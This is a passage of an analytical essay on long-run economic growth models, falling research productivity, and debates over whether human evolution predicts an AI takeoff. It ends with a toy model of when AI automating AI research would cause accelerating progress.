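| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

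The rule fits remarkably well across a range of several thousandfold, given that it has only one parameter. It fits poorly in the early farming period, though, when population grew up to 19 times as fast as the rule implies (around 4000 BC). These misses barely affect the regression, because even an error of 0.1 percentage points is small next to modern growth rates of 1 or 2%.

The same pattern could arise if advances in technology had sped up further advances without any effect from population, which would require φ to be about 4. Kremer used modern evidence to rule this out. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so with φ = 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no increase close to that size occurred.

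### Regions that the sea cut off

Present-day countries are a poor test of whether larger populations invent more, because they copy from one another. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer pointed out, but it could use inventions from anywhere. He needed regions that had been isolated from one another for a very long time, and rising seas had created some at the end of the last ice age. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

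| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | None | 0 |

Around 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but lagged behind the Old World, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had a simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. The last people on tiny Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

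Five regions is a small sample, however, and the larger ones differed in more than population. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and the Old World had nearly all the large animals that became livestock. Tasmania's place in the ranking is also open to the objections that Read and others raised against Henrich.

The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. That estimate is at the low end of the range, so the true gap may be larger. The model does better for Australia and Tasmania, but mainly because it predicts that their densities barely changed in 11,500 years.

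### One accelerating curve

If the same loop operated throughout, farming and industry might be parts of one long acceleration instead of separate events. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve of this kind to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In its basic form the growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

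where *y* is gross world product and *s* a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is anywhere above zero, growth accelerates and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate, using figures back to 10,000 BC, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast.

Such curves have a bad reputation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman's model allows for chance. For example, an epidemic may delay an invention and everything that depends on it. Even so, the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, and the probability in the model that this never happens is about one in 10<sup>69</sup>.

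Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, which would violate the laws of physics. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and thinks it could speed up greatly or collapse. He also argues that constant growth needs explaining more than accelerating growth does. Acceleration follows naturally from theory, whereas standard models produce constant growth only if economists assume that one input grows at a constant rate.

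Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts. Only about a fifth should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness, so the fit is suspiciously close. Perhaps growth was smoother than the model allows, or perhaps the people who compiled the early estimates smoothed them. The model does less well at predicting the Industrial Revolution. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives roughly a one in ten chance of output as high as the estimate for 1820.

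### A series of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same record as long periods of steady growth broken by occasional jumps to a much faster rate. His best model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve, though it also had more adjustable parameters. He estimated doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming. His estimate for industry was 6.3 years, assuming the world was still approaching that rate. The world doesn't seem to have got much closer to it, since output took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

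According to Hanson's fit, the world economy doubled about nine times during the hunting era, growing nearly 500-fold at a constant rate. If a larger population had caused faster percentage growth, as in Kremer's model, growth should have sped up enormously during that era. On this reading, the feedback between population and growth was too weak to cause acceleration within an era, and something else must explain the jumps between eras.

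Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, defines meta-innovation as an improvement in how people (or, earlier, species) try out new things and spread the ones that work. He counts four large cases and thinks they all mainly helped innovations spread, rather than helping to create them.

| Change | Doubling time afterwards | How innovations spread, in Hanson's account |
|---|---|---|
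| Natural selection | 30 million years (largest brain size) | Reproduction passes on useful traits |
| Culture | 250,000 years (population) | People copy useful behaviour |
| Farming | 1,000 years (population) | Dense, settled groups join one network of travel, trade and conquest |
| Industry | 15 years (world output) | Experts share techniques over long distances through science |

Hanson is fairly sure of the explanations for natural selection and culture, less sure about farming, and calls science his bet. A reader objected that creation and spread are hard to separate even in the oldest cases. Natural selection works on small copying errors, and people who copy a technique also change it, so the same process creates and spreads new variants.

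Still, the spread of techniques could matter a great deal for the feedback loop. A technique that spreads from one valley across a continent can be combined with many more techniques, and it is less likely to be lost when a few people die. In the earlier threshold model, that would mean stronger feedback and less forgetting.

Hanson adds that sex, language, writing and computers did not noticeably change the growth rate when they appeared. He suspects they were necessary but not sufficient. This agrees with the histories of single inventions, which show large gains but no sustained acceleration.

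The two readings are closer than they seem. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, growth within an era brings the next era nearer, which is also a feedback loop, but with long pauses. Extrapolating from the earlier changes, he expects another within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. Four past cases, one of them measured in brain size, are weak evidence for such a precise forecast.

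### What early population figures can show

Both readings depend on population estimates for periods without censuses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for the sources of these estimates. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this continued an older trend, and a single transition fits the data at least as well.

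Kremer had anticipated part of the problem. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. But one systematic error at the right date can create the pattern. His main series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% afterwards. If the figure for AD 1 should be 255 million, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. That correction is plausible, because two other series in Kremer's own appendix have 256 million and 300 million people at about that date.

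Kremer reported that population still predicts growth in those other series. It does, but mostly because growth accelerated in the last few centuries, which nobody disputes. When Garfinkel used only data up to 1700, he could not distinguish the pattern from exponential growth. He put little weight on this result either, because the data were so poor.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that when data are bad, people should fall back on what seemed likely beforehand, and that one noisy, accelerating process is simpler than several separate ones. Growth since 1500, where the figures are better, also looks like acceleration rather than a switch between two constant rates. Garfinkel answered that a transition need not be neat, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas may have given population a one-off boost in those centuries. He also thought that growth had different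 sources in different eras. For foragers it may have come largely from human evolution, and for farmers from clearing land and spreading crops, neither of which depends mainly on invention.

Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. That seems fair. Growth in industrial times is far faster than anything before it, and farming societies almost certainly grew faster than foragers. But we can't tell from the present estimates whether growth rose smoothly between those periods, and fitting more elaborate curves to them won't help.

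### Why the acceleration ended

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2019. In Kremer's model, the acceleration itself leads to this decline. He first assumed that population adjusts instantly to technology, but people can only have children so fast. While technology improved by a few hundredths of a per cent a year, births could keep up and incomes stayed low. Eventually technology improved too fast for births to keep up, and income per person began to rise.

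Higher incomes at first meant more surviving children, but later meant fewer births. Kremer mentions several reasons economists have proposed, including the rising value of parents' time, especially women's, and longer education. Demographers use the term "demographic transition" for the change from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's article for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the result as a flip. New ideas about wheat and sheep had once produced more people at much the same standard of living, but in the last century most of the world has had fewer children and become richer.

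This broke the strongest part of the loop, in which better technology supports more people. In Kremer's numbers, that link accounted for 3.6 of the total elasticity of 4. Without it, only the direct effect of 0.4 remains, which is well below 1, so technological growth fades if population levels off.

Spending more on research doesn't by itself restore the link, because researchers' wages rise with everyone else's. If income per person doubles and a country doubles its research budget, it can hire about as many researchers as before. To employ more, it needs a larger population or a larger share of its people in research.

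Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year, partly because research employed a rising share of the workforce. That share can keep rising for a long time but not forever, since it can't exceed 100%.

### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much extra research it took to keep growth steady. They defined research productivity as

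$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{percentage growth per year}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Constant research productivity would correspond to φ = 1 in Jones's equation.

Their main example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. The number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the extra researchers would have raised growth to about 630% a year, doubling transistor counts every 40 days.

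"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in almost every other area it examines. Productivity fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the firms sampled, by around 10% a year on average.

Slowing progress within each field wouldn't matter if new fields appeared often enough, as when electric power followed steam. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues also examined the whole US economy using total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the extra researchers, since growth in total factor productivity had dropped by less than half. In the published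 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that American research effort must double every 13 years to maintain the same growth.

### Objections to the measure

These figures depend on what counts as one idea, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues showed by redoing the calculation for chips in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Engineers were adding transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. For the same transistor counts, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

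Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues also accuse them of changing the definition between cases. Bloom's team counted years of life saved for medicine, because life expectancy rises by similar amounts each year, but counted percentage increases for crop yields, which have risen in much the same way. If economists choose the definition to match the past trend, that choice makes the output of ideas look constant, so measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

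Total factor productivity is also a weak measure of innovation because it is a residual, which picks up other changes such as workers moving from inefficient firms to efficient ones. This weakness matters because the economy-wide figures are the only part of the study that covers new fields. Nicholas Bloom himself said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the important question is whether enough new ones appear.

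The criticism is a good reason not to say that ideas in the ordinary sense are running out, since a chip designer today adds vastly more transistors than one did in 1971. But the criticism weakens the conclusion about acceleration much less, because the elasticity test concerns percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues' definition is the right one for that test, at least for chips and for the economy as a whole.

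### The elasticity these numbers imply

The two calculations for chips are in fact compatible, and together they narrow down φ. Each researcher adds more transistors than before, so past progress helps and φ is above zero. Each researcher adds a smaller percentage than before, so φ is below 1. If doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, research productivity changes in proportion to *A*<sup>φ−1</sup>. It fell 18-fold while the number of transistors rose about 1.16 million-fold, so

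$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{\ln 18}{\ln 1{,}160{,}000} \approx 0.8$$

This estimate already includes any help that better computers gave chip designers, so this feedback loop, though strong, was not enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

For the American economy, φ is much lower, at roughly −2 if total factor productivity rose three- or fourfold while research productivity fell 41-fold. Kremer got 0.4 because he counted the whole population as potential inventors, and population grew far more slowly than research effort. The estimate also depends on the units, since a 1% gain in total factor productivity is not comparable to 1% more transistors, but changing units in this way cannot move φ from one side of 1 to the other. Accounting for duplicated work brings the estimate closer to 1 but leaves it below, provided that extra researchers help at all.

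An elasticity below 1 means that percentage growth slows when the number of researchers is constant. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky therefore expects stagnation by default and thinks reforming scientific culture can do less than increasing the number of people able to innovate. He considers population growth, better opportunities in poor countries, and advanced AI as ways to keep that number rising.

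Roodman shows that growth can accelerate even as each improvement in technology gets harder, as long as the growing economy supplies enough additional inputs. This happened in Kremer's account, where existing technology had an elasticity of only 0.4 and population growth made up the difference. Births no longer rise with output, so growth can accelerate this way again only if a larger economy can produce many more researchers, human or otherwise.

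## Whether the human case tells us anything about AI

Software that can do research could supply those extra researchers without waiting for births. Since at least 2008, forecasters have argued about whether it would also set off an acceleration like the human one. Much of the argument depends on how they explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### Small differences, large results

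AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out the basic argument under the name "hominid variation". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work in most fields.) Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids, despite the small evolutionary distance between them. So somewhere near the human level, small changes began to bring very large returns. If AI researchers reach a similar point, a modest improvement could have enormous effects.

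AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, was not persuaded by the human case. It measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once. It found that jumps of more than ten years are rare, with about five confirmed cases and several likely ones, so forecasters need a good reason to expect one in AI. The group also doubted that humans owe their success to individual intelligence, since language and other ways of sharing innovations might explain it.

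Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute the human rise to crossing a threshold in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and they evolved to that size gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to nuclear fission. If each fission triggers 0.99 others on average, a single one leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If each triggers 1.01, the reaction is about 20,000 times larger after a thousand rounds. A little more uranium is enough to turn the first case into the second. They think AI will probably cross a threshold too, but they don't know whether that requires a model three or four times larger or a new architecture and a decade of research.

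A threefold or fourfold increase in size, like that from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, seems to be common in AI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, equivalent to five or six chimpanzee-to-human increases in a row. The models improved greatly, but none of those increases started runaway acceleration.

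There could still be a threshold at a larger scale. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* puts the number of connections in the human brain at about 10<sup>15</sup>, more than 500 times GPT-4's estimated number of parameters, though it is unclear how many parameters one connection is equivalent to. But AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware were a cheap way to make large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached human-level AI.

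### What natural selection rewarded

In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology or building on other chimpanzees' knowledge. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things might therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Once such abilities began to increase reproductive success, selection for them became stronger and they improved quickly.

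AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. They should adopt each improvement as it becomes available, so usefulness should rise more steadily. A commenter in the later debate compared the human case to a physicist who learns abstract algebra very quickly because a physics problem requires it. Someone who tracked only the physicist's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the physicist had been getting steadily better at physics for years.

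Christiano still expected very fast change. He forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% when he wrote. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether weaker AI systems will transform the economy before much stronger ones arrive.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky objected that it explained away a fact about how minds can be built. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design a nuclear power station. He concluded that a few genetic changes must be able to give an ape a great many abilities, regardless of what selection rewarded, and that AI developers might find something equivalent by accident.

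He also argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its pile of uranium was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

These examples show that gradual technical progress can have sudden results, but not that progress in AI will. Yudkowsky acknowledged that models such as GPT-3, released in 2020, were already broad in a shallow way, and in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage. A broad but unreliable AI system can earn money because people can do the parts it does badly, whereas an animal has to do everything necessary to survive. AI therefore has more room for useful intermediate stages than apes did, which supports Christiano's view. This doesn't settle whether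 a much more general design lies beyond those stages.

### What developers might overlook

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, and the chance of that would be only 15% if they were independent. Ngo considered these numbers very rough, though, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

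Ngo's doubt about developers came partly from history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, AI researchers dismissed the approach that modern AI uses. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

AI developers may be especially prone to such oversights because training algorithms, not engineers, set the details of neural networks. Developers understand those details poorly, so they may not notice that something important is missing. They may also be unable to specify what they want, so they train systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope that broader skills follow. In that case, their work would resemble natural selection more than Christiano supposes.

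The size of the resulting jump depends on how ideas interact with computing power. If more computing power can substitute for a missing idea, its steady growth smooths progress. If the idea instead makes computing power more valuable, the jump is bigger when developers find the idea late, because they have far more hardware by then. Ngo leaned towards the second possibility.

Christiano's side can answer that developers may overlook some things as long as they keep judging systems by how useful they are, whereas selection on apes did not judge them by how useful they were for culture. AI Impacts found few large jumps in other technologies, even though those technologies also had ideas that were overlooked for a long time. Ngo replied that other fields depend less directly on a resource that is rapidly getting cheaper. He may be right, but a late discovery explains only a single jump. Progress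 would keep accelerating only if the discovery also helped developers find the next one.

### Culture as the removal of a barrier

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed that culture caused the human rise by removing a barrier to passing on what people had learned. In most animals, he argued, what individuals learn disappears when they die, and only slight genetic changes pass to the next generation. Our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but this mattered little while each generation had to start again.

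Pope's rough figures suggest how much learning had been wasted. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

In his view, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it across millions of much smaller ones. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would yield far less than humans gained from culture.

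Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, replied that we don't understand the origin of culture well enough to say this. Other animals pass on plenty of information without genes. Their young imitate them, for example, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so. If passing on more learning would have brought such large gains, it is odd that animals with these abilities didn't come to do it.

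Kulveit suggested that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution. Once ideas spread faster than they died out, they began to evolve too, across many brains at once, and this produced useful techniques such as fire, symbolic language and trade. He illustrated this with an imaginary world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits works as a magic spell that makes a human ancestor 50% fitter. The ancestors could have had enough memory to store the string a million years before discovering it. Their fitness would then rise suddenly, and measuring how much information they could transmit would give no warning.

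Pope answered that other animals' channels for passing on knowledge are already full and give every generation the same head start, whereas human culture can pass on a growing amount. Kulveit doubted this because mirror neurons seemed able to carry far more than monkeys pass on.

Neither of them has the evidence to settle what happened. This weakens Pope's broadest conclusion, that forecasters should ignore human evolution altogether, because that conclusion requires knowing the mechanism. His narrower claim about wasted computation holds up better, since it depends on how developers train models. The narrower claim doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Pope thought a feedback loop could still arise if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, though he expected a less abrupt change than the human one.

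### One step up, or continuing acceleration

The disagreement matters because removing a barrier brings a finite gain, though possibly a huge one, whereas a feedback loop can keep producing more. The gain from removing a barrier is limited to what the population already had, such as the learning that used to die with each generation.

A small model can separate the two. Suppose each generation discovers one new skill without help and passes on a fixed share of all the skills it knows. In the right-hand column, existing skills also help people discover six more per generation for every 100 skills known.

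| Share of skills passed on | Number of skills without feedback | Number of skills with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Levels off at 10 | Levels off at 25 |
| 93% | Levels off at about 14 | Levels off at 100 |
| 95% | Levels off at 20 | Keeps growing, eventually by 1% a generation |
| 99% | Levels off at 100 | Keeps growing, eventually by 5% a generation |
| 100% | Grows by one skill a generation | Keeps growing, eventually by 6% a generation |

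Without feedback, better transmission produces at most a higher plateau or slow, steady growth. Ngo cited an improvement in transmission from 90% to 95% as a reason to expect an abrupt rise in the value of culture, because it doubles how long a skill survives on average. It also doubles the plateau in this model. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total could rise smoothly even if each skill became teachable quite suddenly.

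With feedback, going from 93% to 95% turns a plateau into endless growth. Removing a barrier can therefore start a feedback loop, and a historian who looked only at the moment of change could not tell whether the barrier's removal or the loop mattered more. Later growth would be more informative. Even the right-hand column settles into exponential growth rather than self-sustaining acceleration, because its feedback is linear.

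Some of the human record looks like the removal of a barrier. Stone toolmaking stayed roughly within reach of untaught individuals for most of 2.7 million years, then became much more complex after about 600,000 years ago, as it might if people had begun to reliably pass on what they learned. Hanson reads economic history as a series of eras with steady growth inside each and a jump between them, which also looks more like a few barriers falling than one continuous loop.

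Other features fit a loop better. In Colagè and d'Errico's data, new techniques became established about 14 times as often between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago as between 600,000 and 400,000 years ago. Farming and industry then raised growth again, and no known change in brains explains this. Removing one barrier once cannot account for repeated rises. Innovation also did not immediately become 100,000 times faster. Pope's figure counts updates in brains, not innovations, but the slow start suggests either that his barrier fell gradually or that removing it was only part of the cause.

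Even if human innovation accelerated because several barriers fell in turn, including poor memory, distance and the cost of copying books, people removed many of them with inventions such as writing and printing, which makes the sequence a loop. The human record is therefore evidence for a loop overall, but it doesn't show that the loop was strong at every stage, and much of its strength probably came from population growth.

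For AI progress to continue accelerating, then, it would have to keep removing obstacles to further progress faster than new ones appear. Finding one large improvement that developers have missed would not be enough.

### How much of the gain AI has already had

Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to draw on, so being very good at learning from others gave them little advantage. But without good learners, knowledge did not accumulate. The two had to grow together, which may help explain why the process was slow at first and then fast. Language models began with a vast stock of human writing, so they have already had much of the benefit of culture and are unlikely to repeat this part of human history.

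Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. But they argue that humans may have needed several abilities at once to cross their threshold. AI could be ahead in some of these abilities and behind in others, such as long-term memory, and make a large practical leap when the last one becomes good enough.

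Memory is a plausible candidate. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4 and then asking about it in a new conversation, where the model would be unable to answer. A language model is like Pope's animals in this respect, because what it learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Chatbots can now save notes between conversations, but notes are a limited substitute for learning a skill. If developers found a cheap way for models to keep what they learn in use, that would remove a real barrier.

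It is uncertain how much that would achieve. Pope's argument suggests a modest gain, because a model does most of its learning in training and keeps what it learns. The gain could be larger for systems that work on hard problems for a long time and discover things nobody has written down.

Learning from human culture also has a limit. An AI system that had perfectly absorbed everything people have written could combine it to draw new conclusions, but it would eventually need new discoveries. Human knowledge will grow at roughly the human pace until AI systems add substantially to it. Because AI systems have already absorbed so much of it, another sudden gain from reading is less likely. What they have already absorbed has little bearing on how fast they could add to human knowledge, which depends on whether their discoveries help them make further discoveries.

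### Copying and sharing between machines

A person may need ten years to become a good engineer, and can then pass on the skill only through years of teaching. A developer can copy a trained model exactly and run it on any suitable hardware. This seems to give AI a much stronger form of cultural learning than humans ever had.

One version of this argument says that the first AGI system would suddenly become a huge number of AGI systems. AI Impacts replied that software is normally easy to copy, and that this rarely causes jumps. A new audio player spreads easily to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copies of a new AI system would likewise mostly replace copies of its predecessor. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but AI Impacts could not see how it would create one.

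The reply works for jumps, but copying could also strengthen a feedback loop without any jump. Exact copying, shown in the bottom row of the table, reduces forgetting almost to zero. With feedback, even a modest flow of discoveries then grows without limit.

The length of a generation also affects how fast skills grow. If a generation lasts 20 years, growth of 1% a generation is about 0.05% a year. If AI systems could complete the same cycle of learning, discovering and teaching in a month, growth of 1% a cycle would be almost 13% a year. But a faster cycle doesn't change which row of the table applies. With 93% transmission, the number of skills still levels off at 100, only sooner.

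A million copies of a model are also not equivalent to a million different inventors. Earlier work on cultural evolution found that a community in which everyone copies one person can behave like a much smaller one, and copies of a single model are an extreme case. They have the same blind spots and may try the same bad ideas, so AI's advantage over human culture is real but smaller than the number of copies suggests. Developers can reduce this overlap by giving copies different tasks or training them differently, then sharing whatever works.

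### What forecasters can infer

The human case shows that modest biological changes can lead to enormous changes in what a species achieves, but it is much weaker evidence about how easily this happens. However unlikely it was for a species to become intelligent enough to ask this question, anyone asking it must live on a planet where one did. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* describes this as an observer-selection effect. How much it weakens the evidence depends on disputed principles of reasoning about one's own existence. Complex learning and memory evolved separately in several lineages, which is better evidence that those abilities are not extraordinarily hard to reach, but only one lineage built a technological civilisation.

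Forecasters therefore shouldn't use human evolution to predict when AI will accelerate or how fast. The evidence they need about AI depends on which explanation they think applies. If they expect a barrier to fall, they should be able to name a large resource that present systems waste, such as what those systems learn in use, and estimate how much recovering it would help. If they expect a loop, they need to know how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

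A smooth benchmark trend doesn't settle whether AI progress could suddenly accelerate. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found a roughly exponential trend over several years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring, because in a nuclear pile the number of fissions that each fission triggers also rises smoothly as it passes 1. A steady rise in what AI systems can do may likewise take the feedback past the point where growth becomes self-sustaining, without a kink in the benchmark graph.

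A growing loop is also hard to see while people still do most of the work. Suppose people contribute 100 units of AI progress a year and AI systems contribute 2, with the AI contribution doubling every year. Total progress in each of the first six years is 102, 104, 108, 116, 132 and 164 units. The first three increases are only about 2%, 4% and 7%, which would be easy to mistake for noise. The example shows only that several years of apparently steady progress would not rule out such a loop, not that one exists, because the yearly doubling is an assumption.

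World output may give no earlier warning. Christiano expects its growth to speed up noticeably before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to trend until very late, because regulations and slow adoption will keep earlier systems from having much economic effect. If he is right, economic statistics would look normal even while AI was advancing quickly inside the companies building it.

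A smooth trend is compatible with a later acceleration but is not evidence for one. Almost any technology has a smooth trend, and AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate. Anyone forecasting acceleration should therefore state what evidence would count against it. For example, it would count against the forecast if AI systems took over a large and rising share of AI research but AI progress, with hardware and human effort held constant, got no faster.

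## When AI that speeds up AI research would cause acceleration

In 1965, I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an intelligence explosion (Forethought, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind.

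The loop can start with much weaker machines. Once AI systems do a useful share of AI research, that research yields better systems, which can do a larger share or do their share faster. But Good's argument leaves out how long each redesign takes.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, shows why this matters with a toy model. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of computers, writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18. Two researchers take three months to write six papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later one needs 50% more than the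 last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and all later doublings, however many, happen within eight months of the start. In both cases AI does all the research and each generation improves on the last, as Good imagined, but progress accelerates only in the second case.

### The return to research

The difference between the two cases comes down to the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI software doubles the software's level twice. Each doubling then needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of the software's level also doubles the effective number of researchers, so

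$$\text{next doubling time} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}\times\text{last doubling time}$$

The table applies this to a case in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Effort compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
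| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Under the formula, all the doublings take about 41 months in total if *r* = 2, but more than nine years if *r* = 1.2. A loop can therefore pass the threshold and still speed up quite slowly.

Checking whether *r* is above 1 is equivalent to the elasticity test. With a constant number of researchers, and ignoring duplicated work, φ in Jones's equation equals 1 − 1/*r*. If the number of AI researchers instead grows in proportion to the level of the software, the total elasticity is 1 higher, or 2 − 1/*r*, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. For example, it is 1.5 when *r* = 2 and about 0.57 when *r* = 0.7.

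The same conversion turns the earlier estimate of φ ≈ 0.8 for computer chips into an *r* of about 5, far above 1. Chip progress never accelerated, though, because people did most of the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip didn't double the number of engineers. A high *r* leads to acceleration only when the technology does the research itself.

### Estimating *r* for AI software

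Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by counting how many times software has doubled for each doubling of cumulative human effort. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including training methods, model designs, data and the programs that let a model use tools. Researchers usually measure its level by how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance.

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this improvement with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs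 that solve certain logic problems.

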